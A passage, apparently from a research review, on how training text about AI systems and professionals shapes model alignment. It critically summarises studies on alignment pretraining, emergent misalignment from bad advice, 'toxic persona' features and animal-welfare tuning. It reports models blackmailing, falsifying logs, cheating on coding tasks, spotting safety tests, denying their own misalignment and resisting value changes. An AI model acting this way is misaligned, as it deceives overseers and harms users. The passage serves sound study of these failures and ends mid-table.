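In March 2026, OpenAI tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. Its researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and skipped this step for the third. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

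On the two-option questions, the three versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on good portrayals doing best and the one trained on bad portrayals doing worst. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, especially on the questions without matching documents, and all three versions did much better overall.

The order did not hold on seven chat tests, which included following OpenAI's Model Spec, avoiding deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and leaving safety checks in place when removing them would make a system faster. The versions trained on good and bad portrayals scored similarly on five of the seven. The version trained on good portrayals did better on a blackmail test, and the one trained on bad portrayals did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither.

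The agentic tests included chances to break rules secretly and programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The version with good portrayals did best at refusing to collude with another agent and at not falsifying logs, but worst on a task that involved checking long documents. Averaged over all the agentic tests, the three versions didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made AI misconduct more salient to the models, so they picked up good habits more readily during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues explained their own surprising result in a similar way. OpenAI also raises the less welcome possibility that the documents taught the models to recognise safety tests. One document, for example, describes a study of an AI monitor that reviews code from another AI system.

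### Why the results differ

The three sets of experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Tice and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues (stories) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Claude models, size unpublished | About the size of o4-mini, unpublished |
| Added text | AI systems facing the test's dilemmas | AI characters who follow the constitution, with their reasons | A selection of the documents Tice and colleagues wrote |
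| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | 14 million tokens, or 30 million alongside other documents | 340 million tokens |
| Stage | Pretraining and midtraining, or late only | After pretraining | After pretraining |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, with some safety data | Mostly ordinary chats | Reasoning tasks, with no safety data |
| Tests | Two-option questions | Simulated workplace tasks | Two-option questions, chats and agentic tasks |
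| Good portrayals compared with | Bad portrayals, filtered data and ordinary data | No stories | Bad portrayals and no documents |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tests. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions for their main results, and OpenAI found the same order on those questions. The models Tice and colleagues trained were too weak for agentic tasks, so OpenAI's results on such tasks don't contradict anything Tice and colleagues measured.

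OpenAI's results look more like Anthropic's when we use the same control. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues compared training on good stories with training on no stories. In OpenAI's blackmail tests, the version trained on good portrayals also did substantially better than the version trained on none. But the version trained on bad portrayals did better than none too, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic didn't test bad stories, so some of its improvement could also have come from reading about AI and ethics, regardless of how AI was portrayed.

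Differences in post-training could explain why OpenAI's effects faded. OpenAI's models improved on nearly all the chat tests during reinforcement learning, even though none of the tasks taught safety, so later training was changing their behaviour with or without the documents. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. Anthropic found a benefit that lasted through reinforcement learning, but it used constitution documents and rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's post-training may also have contained little to connect the AI systems in the documents with the assistant the model was being trained to be. Minder and colleagues found that their first-person comments affected the assistant only if there was such a connection.

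Some other differences explain less. OpenAI wonders whether 340 million tokens were too few, but Anthropic got an effect from 14 million. Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic's models were also commercial. The training stage may have mattered, since good portrayals survived post-training best when Tice and colleagues added them from the start. But Anthropic's stories worked even though they also came after pretraining.

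The remaining possible explanation is the text itself. The scenario documents mainly report what an AI system chose in a particular dilemma, whereas Anthropic's stories describe a character's habits of mind in everyday situations. A model might find it easier to apply those habits to an unfamiliar task. Training a model on Anthropic's stories, then using OpenAI's post-training and tests, would show whether this is the reason, especially if compared with a model trained on matching stories in which the AI characters reason badly.

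### What later training leaves in place

There is some theory behind the idea that early training has a lasting hold on a model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, and tend to return to their pretraining when something disturbs them. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Suppose the model has learned a huge pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂, and then trains on a little unrelated data. According to their analysis, its fit to the two sets changes so that roughly

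|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a set and Δ is how far the model's predictions move away from it. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large, the model loses 10,000 times as much of its alignment as of its pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull.

In one experiment, they trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe answers became unsafe fastest at first, and then their decline slowed. The initial decline was steeper in larger models (the sizes tested were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining. In another experiment, they saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one always gave a lower loss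 than the reverse, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721.

The first experiment doesn't quite show a return to pretraining. The unsafe answers taught the opposite of the safe ones, so the models could have been learning from the new examples, and those with the best scores had the most room to get worse. The formula also includes only the size of each dataset, not the order in which the model sees them. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, 500 million tokens of good portrayals at the end of training changed the model more than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout, when measured before post-training.

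Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity by training their finished models on a further 1.86 million conversations, containing multiple-choice questions and Python programming, to see whether the old differences would return. Each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed close to its level after post-training, so ordinary further training didn't erase the benefit of good portrayals. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports did erase it, and all four main models showed emergent misalignment. The model trained on good portrayals recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

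Ordinary fine-tuning can also change a model's opinions quickly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training, using 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became more supportive of immigration. Neither dataset's makers had set out to teach political opinions, but each model moved towards the most common position in its data. Of the relevant examples, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive.

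According to Bhatia and colleagues, preference training then changed the models much less because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. Their figures include some sizeable exceptions, such as a 27-point rise in supportive answers about climate change under one method. When they wrote pairs of answers with opposing values, preference training could change the models substantially, depending on the method. PPO still changed them little because it penalises departures from the starting model.

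*Value Drifts* shows that fine-tuning can quickly replace a model's opinion on a subject the fine-tuning examples cover. This fits the argument that models fall back on early data only for subjects that later data doesn't cover. Chat datasets contain plenty of opinions about immigration but probably few examples of an AI system deciding whether to accept its replacement. The paper doesn't compare different pretraining data, so it can't show how much of a pretrained model's outlook survives fine-tuning.

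A study of politeness found more lasting differences. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave models situations in which, for example, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The model chose among eight replies, made up of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The researchers then used a psychological model of polite speech to work out what the choices implied. It gives each reply u a total value of

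U(u) = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression

where information is how well the reply conveys the true opinion, kindness is how good it makes the listener feel, and impression is how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The three weights, ω₁ to ω₃, describe the speaker's priorities.

Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on two sets of human or synthetic feedback with two methods, for eight combinations in total. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Both models became more informative with one feedback set than with the other, but Qwen still put more weight than Llama on being informative and less on the impression it made.

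The researchers attribute this lasting difference to the choice of base model and its pretraining data. However, they started from the chat versions of Qwen and Llama, which their developers had already post-trained. If fine-tuning shapes a model's values as strongly as *Value Drifts* suggests, that earlier post-training could have caused the difference. The two models also differ in design. A cleaner experiment could give the same feedback to the models that Tice and colleagues have released, which share a design and differ mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

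## Expert material from medicine, law and other professions

Training text also portrays people at work. An assistant giving medical or legal advice may take after the doctors and lawyers in that text more than any fictional AI system. Suppose a pharmacist writes up a case in which a man taking warfarin, a blood thinner, asked her for ibuprofen. She sold him paracetamol instead, because the first two drugs together can cause bleeding, and rang his doctor about a bruise she couldn't explain. A model could learn several things from her account:

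- facts, such as the danger of combining the two drugs
- standards of care, such as when to warn someone, refer them to a colleague or admit doubt
- a professional's character, in this case someone who takes trouble over a stranger.

Knowing when to admit doubt is useful in almost any field, whereas a fact about warfarin is no use in a tenancy dispute. Character traits could carry over even more widely, because people who are careful about one thing are often careful about others, and a model that has learned to predict what people write has probably picked up this pattern. Good expert material might therefore improve a model's conduct far outside the expert's field, and bad material might damage it, though the evidence is strongest for damage.

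### Bad advice in eight fields

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and found that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether bad professional advice has the same effect.

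Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones contained more technical detail. No professional wrote the data, so it only imitates expert advice. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the resulting models 44 questions on other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

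All the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect was about equally strong in every field, and stronger than after training on insecure code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that another model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time after training on the wrong career advice, although a different judge rated the answers.

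Oddly, wrong mathematics does as much harm as wrong medicine, even though a mistake in algebra seldom hurts anyone. Wang and colleagues think the advice sets had a stronger effect than the code because of how they generated the advice, which might also explain why the effects were so similar across fields. Vetter and colleagues couldn't reliably cause misalignment with human-written web pages, which is another reason to doubt that real bad advice would have as strong an effect.

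Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent and replaced with new samples.

The effect doesn't depend on imitating another model's wording. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers about health, law, cars or code. The model became misaligned in many of these cases, especially if it had no earlier safety training.

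Studies disagree about how many models are vulnerable to emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. In a repeat of the test with medical data, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading in 67 per cent of cases. But in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, every model tested, including small ones, became misaligned after a single pass through the bad advice. Developers therefore can't rely on a small model or a short training run to prevent misalignment.

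### The persona account

Wrong advice about brakes doesn't tell a model to rob banks, so something must connect the two. Wang and colleagues propose that the connection is a character. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and its probability for an answer can be written as a sum over them:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(c) × P(answer | question, c)

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can make those answers more likely by increasing the weight the model gives to characters who would say them. For example, a malicious adviser might start with one ten-thousandth of a careful adviser's weight but be 50 times as likely to give each wrong answer. If the model updated its weights by Bayes' rule, the malicious adviser would have more weight than the careful one after three examples. Real training is much slower, but it may move in the same direction. Once the malicious character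 has enough weight, it also affects answers about money and politics.

Wrong answers can come from incompetence as well as bad intent, so the effect of training on them should depend on which one the model infers. Betley and colleagues tested this by presenting the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Inferred intent might also help explain why subtle errors have a slightly larger effect, because someone who knows enough to write a convincing wrong answer is less likely to have made an honest mistake.

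To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, as Vetter and colleagues later did to trace similar features to web pages. They worked in four steps:

1. They compared the model's internal activity on the test questions before and after training on bad advice.
2. Out of 2.1 million features, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
3. They turned each of these up in the original model and down in the misaligned ones, and selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.
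4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote in their traces that they were playing a "bad boy" persona.

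Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences overlapped heavily across medicine, finance, sport and code.

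Blocking this shared pattern during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the pattern to the untouched model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the block may have removed its ability to act as a reckless adviser at all. That would prevent misalignment from spreading without showing how it spreads.

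*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat language models like people, and argues for studying emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from training data. The two views may not differ much, because a "persona" could be a group of behaviours that often occur together in text, so that strengthening one strengthens the rest. The word is misleading if it suggests a single, consistent, malicious character.

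### Models that describe themselves as safe

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested how consistent the character is. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model 350 questions on subjects such as dangerous advice and discrimination. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

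| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |

The models trained on bad legal and security advice were among the most harmful, but they always identified with the aligned system. When the insecure-code model had to pick out its own answer from a pair, it recognised its harmless answers 97 per cent of the time and its harmful ones only 14 per cent of the time. Asking the models about their values would therefore have missed three of the six harmful ones, but these three rated themselves as somewhat less aligned than the original model when given a more graduated scale.

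The model trained on bad financial advice admitted to being misaligned, which is hard to explain if the denials came from a malicious character lying about itself. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data changes harmful behaviour without changing the traits that determine how a model describes itself.

The financial, medical and sports sets came from one research team, and the other three came from elsewhere. Something in how that team wrote its examples, rather than the professional fields themselves, may have made those models describe themselves as misaligned. Generating all six sets in the same way would help settle this.

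### How much bad advice it takes

Real training sets mix good and bad answers. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, whereas 75 per cent of the code examples had to be insecure. The toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, a level at which the test questions did not yet reveal any misalignment.

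Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a larger set of mixing experiments on GPT-4o in coding, finance, health and law. They used 6,000 examples each time and measured two outcomes. For technical quality, a language model judged answers to questions in the field. For moral behaviour, another test used general questions from the earlier studies of emergent misalignment. These are the results for law, with technical quality recalculated from the published counts of answers:

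| Share of wrong answers in training | Poor or dangerous legal answers: obvious errors | Poor or dangerous legal answers: subtle errors | Immoral general answers: obvious errors | Immoral general answers: subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 29.7% | 46.5% |
| 75% | 41% | 10% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 50% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Damaging moral behaviour took more bad data than damaging technical quality. When 90 per cent of the training answers were wrong, subtle errors damaged moral behaviour more than obvious ones did, but damaged technical quality slightly less. The judge may have missed some subtle legal mistakes, which would inflate the technical scores. Finance followed a similar pattern. In coding, 49 per cent of the technical answers were poor or dangerous at the worst ratio of bad to good training data, but the judge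 rated none of the general answers as immoral.

The published tables contain errors. A column headed "Alignment %" gives 0 in every row where no answer was poor or dangerous, though the correct figure is presumably 100. The results for moral behaviour in health are identical to those for finance, to the last digit, so the study has no usable result on whether bad health data affects moral behaviour. This is unfortunate because health is the domain where Wang and colleagues found misalignment with the smallest amount of bad data.

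The study's text is also inconsistent about training sets with 10 to 25 per cent wrong answers. The abstract reports a dramatic loss of technical quality but no moral effect, the results section reports no significant effect of either kind, and the conclusion reports serious technical and moral damage. The counts of poor and dangerous answers best match the results section.

Answers rated "excellent" became much rarer after fine-tuning. In law, they fell from 78 per cent for the original GPT-4o to 9 per cent, even when nine tenths of the training answers were correct. But Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a model on entirely correct answers, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop, rather than the incorrect answers.

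Their moral tests may also have missed some misalignment, because they set the model to give its most probable answer and harmful answers often appear only in some attempts. In the experiments by Weckauff and colleagues, the harmful share was higher for every model when they took the worst of ten answers. A mixture that looks safe in a single attempt could still produce occasional harmful answers.

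The proportion of bad answers seems to matter more than their number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, training Olmo 3 on about 295 randomly chosen pieces of bad career advice alone made it slightly more misaligned than training it on the full set of 5,900. In the finance and law experiments, the GPT-4o models whose training data had 10 per cent wrong answers, or about 600 examples, gave no immoral answers. The models and tests were different, but the comparison suggests that correct answers in the training data can counteract bad ones.

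Removing the most influential fifth of the bad career advice reduced Olmo 3's misalignment only from 45 to about 40 per cent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. A developer who deletes the most influential examples may therefore leave most of the misalignment in place.

Bad data could also do more harm when it covers several fields, because a model that gives bad advice about both medicines and mortgages is less likely to be imitating someone who is ignorant of just one subject. Nadaf tested this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over medicine, finance, sport and code, and measured how much training raised the log-probability of prewritten misaligned answers. It rose by 12.6 units more than when Nadaf trained on the fields separately and merged the results.

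This experiment is weak evidence that spreading bad data over more fields leads to worse behaviour. A matching mixture of harmless data raised the same measure by 115.2 units, compared with 128.2 for the bad mixture, so bad advice doesn't explain most of the rise. When the measure also included aligned answers, the comparison with the merged model reversed. In free writing, 26.9 per cent of answers from the four-field model were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent for single-field models, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on only finance and code had a higher rate than the four-field model, at 41.0 per cent.

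### Teaching medical ethics directly

Two recent projects tried to teach models good professional conduct. In *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics* (Jin, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the expertise came mainly from documents. The team collected 260 Chinese laws, clinical standards and ethical guidelines, and extracted 1,278 rules covering 12 kinds of difficult situation, such as organ transplants and end-of-life care. The training took five steps:

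1. A language model wrote questions based on the rules, in the style of real requests to medical chatbots.
2. Human annotators judged answers from 12 models on six points: whether they broke a rule, encouraged something unsafe, recognised the ethical problem, cited the relevant norms, gave practical advice and showed empathy.
3. The team trained an evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter model, to reproduce these judgements.
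4. DeepSeek R1 answered new questions, and the team kept only answers that got full marks from the evaluator.
5. A much smaller model with 7 billion parameters trained on those answers. The team then wrote more questions about the situations it handled badly and repeated the process, for five rounds in all.

The main text describes the annotators as experts in medicine and bioethics, but the ethics statement says they were six undergraduates aged 18 to 20 with some training in both. They contributed judgements, the documents provided the professional standards, and DeepSeek R1 provided the wording.

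One question came from a sperm donor whose doctor had asked him for photographs and family details for prospective parents. Before training, the model gave him tips on data security. After training, it told him that the request might break donor confidentiality rules and suggested he raise it with the hospital's ethics committee.

The share of risky answers fell from 16.2 to 3.2 per cent, about the same as for the full-size DeepSeek R1, and the average quality score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 out of 1. These tests used the same six criteria as the selection of training answers, so the model had been trained on exactly what they measured. Its factual knowledge improved much less. Accuracy on drug safety rose from 34.7 to 52.8 per cent, still far below the 73.0 per cent of an ordinary Qwen model of similar size. A model can therefore learn to write answers that look careful and well referenced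 without having enough medical knowledge to make them safe.

SafeMed-R1 (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used far more human expertise. Language models wrote reasoning for more than 300,000 medical exam questions, and 160 physicians from 14 specialties checked and scored it over two months. They left 81 per cent of the items unchanged and revised 16 per cent. A separate expert panel annotated cases on ethics and safety, including consent, privacy and medication errors. The team trained Qwen3-32B on all this material by supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 requests designed to provoke unsafe answers, with a reward model that applied medical-ethics criteria.

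| Model | Medical exams | Medical safety | Medical ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 81.3 | 80.7 |

Scores for safety and ethics rose by about 16 points each, mostly during supervised fine-tuning, while exam scores rose by only 2 points. This suggests that the model learned standards of care more than new facts. However, the tests covered the same topics as the training collection, nine for safety and eleven for ethics, so the model may partly have learned which answers score well on them.

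Some independent evidence comes from a small comparison in which five junior doctors and SafeMed-R1 answered 30 invented cases containing medication hazards. Three senior professionals rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The model was about as accurate as the doctors but scored higher for medication safety, with a median of 5 out of 5 compared with 4. The study doesn't report results for the original Qwen3-32B on these cases, so the model's performance may not be due to the training.

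It is also hard to tell how much the physicians themselves contributed. At least two physicians approved each item, which averages about 65 approvals per physician per day, including weekends. Nine in ten were still in specialist training. Comparing a model trained on the checked reasoning with one trained on the unchecked version would show how much their work added. Neither project tested its model outside medicine.

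### Whether good advice spreads as widely

Correct advice didn't improve GPT-4o's results in the bad-advice experiments, but this doesn't rule out a broad effect from good data. The original model gave almost no malicious answers, so a test that counted them had no room to detect an improvement.

To leave room for improvement, Wang and colleagues started with a copy of GPT-4o that training on insecure code had misaligned. After further training on only about 140 examples of correct health advice, 0.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on secure code instead reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent and was also better at stopping the model from writing insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

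Good advice in one field can therefore undo damage that began in another. But GPT-4o had behaved well before its training on insecure code, so a little of any ordinary data might have restored its usual character. The researchers didn't test unrelated data such as cooking recipes or train timetables. Some misalignment may also remain hidden until a prompt resembles the bad training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found with inoculation prompting.

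*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether training on good behaviour in one subject improves behaviour in others. The OpenAI researchers gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one copy, they replaced 5 per cent of the standard training with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour, such as correcting an unsupported medical claim or planning a safe withdrawal from a drug. They then tested both copies on subjects other than health.

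| Test (higher is better) | Standard training | With 5% beneficial health data |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Avoiding deception in reasoning traces | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The copy trained with beneficial health data did better on 17 of 19 tests, and its average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were statistically significant. The abstract also lists an improvement on general misalignment, the measure closest to the bad-advice experiments, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

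A model trained on beneficial behaviour in fields other than health and science did better on tests of health and mental health. Another model, trained on beneficial behaviour in all the fields, including health and science, degraded less than the standard model when the researchers later fine-tuned it on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers.

This is good evidence that the effects of beneficial training can spread beyond its subject, but it isn't quite the reverse of the bad-advice experiments. Wrong advice about cars contains no instruction to be dishonest or seek power, whereas the beneficial conversations came from a project designed to reward 15 general traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The health data may therefore have rewarded broad values even though it covered a narrow subject. Training a model only to give accurate medical answers, then testing it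 for deception in other fields, would be a closer comparison.

The training also used reinforcement learning and conversations written by a language model, so the result doesn't show that training a model on careful case notes, or to imitate good doctors' advice, would have the same effect. Anthropic's advice conversations are some evidence that imitation can work, but they were close in theme to the test.

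There is little evidence that the effects of good expert data spread as widely as those of bad data, and it comes mostly from this study by a single laboratory. Medical projects could add to it with little extra work. The SafeMed-R1 team, for example, already has the original model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the final version, and could give all three the same tests of honesty in finance, law and programming.

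## Writing about animals, a subject the web treats thinly

Animal advocates argue that the web has plenty of expert writing on how to farm and cook animals, but much less on the animals' welfare. Some advocates have trained models on extra text about animals and measured the results, so animal welfare is a useful test of the argument about missing subjects. Most of this research comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a small organisation that wants AI systems to care about animals.

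### What advocates think is missing

Animals can't write, so a model learns about their suffering only from what people say about it. Advocates give several reasons why people say little. Laws can stop activists from finding out about abuse or publishing what they find, few people are interested in the suffering of wild animals, and many would rather not read about the subject.

The main worry is that models can discuss animal suffering but won't mention it unless asked. One advocate imagines a web on which 99.9 per cent of the text about animals deals with their uses and 0.1 per cent with their suffering. A model trained on it could explain the case against factory farming if asked, but its advice on running a more efficient farm might never mention the animals' welfare. The advocate also asked ChatGPT to compare an invented animal, the trepybozaur, with another. The answer covered flavour,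 culture and the environment, and ChatGPT mentioned suffering only after a prompt used the word "intelligence".

The proposed remedy is synthetic text that connects everyday words such as "beef" and "farming" with animal welfare. This could easily go too far. If a model answered a request for a beef recipe by telling the user to go vegan, people would avoid the model and no developer would adopt the method. The percentages are also hypothetical, so someone still has to count what the web contains to support the argument.

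### A test of whether models think of animals

CaML and Sentient Futures, an organisation with similar aims, built a test called Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), formerly the Animal Harm Benchmark. The original version has 26 questions, many of which don't mention animal welfare. In one, a user who has found a shahtoosh shawl in a Delhi market asks whether it is worth the money. *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that at least three endangered antelopes die for each shawl, yet most models address only the price.

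Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, marks each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, and the score is the average. The criteria reward a model for noticing harm to animals, suggesting practical ways to reduce it, citing evidence about what animals can feel, and admitting uncertainty. A refusal scores badly. An answer isn't penalised for considering people's interests, so advice on moving a colony of foxes out of a city park can score well if it compares how different methods would affect the foxes. Control questions test whether a model avoids extending moral concern to things that can't plausibly feel anything.

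A high score means a model reasons about animals as the test's makers think it should. Many people would dispute some of the criteria, such as the one that penalises an answer for suggesting that some species deserve less care than others. CaML also hasn't yet checked Gemini's marks against those of human experts.

ANIMA tests only what a model says. CaML has since built a second test, described in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*. It gives models booking tools and records whether they consider animals when the customer doesn't mention them. This would be a harder test for the training methods below.

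### Training on documents about animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used ANIMA to test how training on about 2,700 synthetic documents affected Llama 3.1 8B. They generated the documents by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a template filled at random from 50 institutions, 40 fields, eight document types and seven styles of argument. The resulting policy memos, research abstracts and news articles described organisations that considered animal welfare and also got better results, but none told the reader to care about animals.

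For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions and answers. In one, a user asks about the treatment of yaks on organic farms and the assistant replies with concern for the yaks. Both copies then had ordinary fine-tuning on examples unrelated to animals. These are their ANIMA scores:

| Unrelated examples | Trained on animal documents | Trained on animal questions and answers |
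|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In a forum post about the work, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) call the values learned from documents "substantially more durable" than those learned from questions and answers. The scores don't support this. The copy trained on documents lost 29 points after 2,500 unrelated examples while the other copy lost none, and after 5,000 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The document copy's training also included about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so its early lead may have come from the amount of text rather than the format.

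Both copies had trained on some animal text, so the closing gap doesn't mean that the text had stopped having an effect. A better comparison used a control model trained on documents about urban density. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7 per cent and the control scored 44.8 per cent. The subject of the documents therefore still made a difference, although 5,000 examples is very little post-training by commercial standards.

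The type of later training also matters. In a related CaML experiment, a model trained on compassionate documents scored 35.7 per cent after fine-tuning for general helpfulness but 65.2 per cent after fine-tuning on code.

Gemini both wrote the documents and marked the answers, which is a problem for these results. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents from three models, training on Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 for Grok-4-Fast's. They suggest that Gemini's broad training makes it better at writing these documents. Gemini might also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing, and using a different judge could test this.

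The documents also contain invented evidence. The template called for realistic statistics and cited "recent Berkeley research" as finding that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities, but it didn't identify any such research. Documents that linked AI systems to compassion in this way raised scores more than documents that left AI out. Anthropic's rule against invented details in its constitution documents would exclude such invented evidence.

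Some effects went beyond animals. On a short test that CaML wrote, the model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards people than the urban-density control, even though the documents never mentioned people. It was also more reluctant to accept changes to its values and deferred less to users. Standard tests of power-seeking and of willingness to accept correction showed no significant change, but a developer would want to investigate the reluctance and lower deference before using the documents.

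### Stating a position or describing a scene

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested whether the style of writing about animals affects what a model learns from it. They used 1,000 pairs of passages, 100 for each of ten features of style, with each passage about 140 characters long. In one pair for moral vocabulary, the first passage describes a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts and calls neglecting them cruelty. The second describes a protocol for removing the animals because they cause obstruction and contamination.

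For each feature, the researchers trained two pretrained models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), separately on the 100 passages with the feature and the 100 without it. They repeated this with five random seeds, for a total of 200 training runs. Each training set was only about 14,000 characters, or roughly five pages.

They then gave the models 50 questions, each with one answer that favoured animal welfare and one that acknowledged the animals' suffering but reached a different conclusion. The two answers used nearly the same vocabulary about animals. The models didn't write anything. Their preference was

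(average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer) − (average log-probability per token of the other answer)

The table shows how much higher or lower this preference was after training on passages with each feature than after training on passages without it.

| Feature | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
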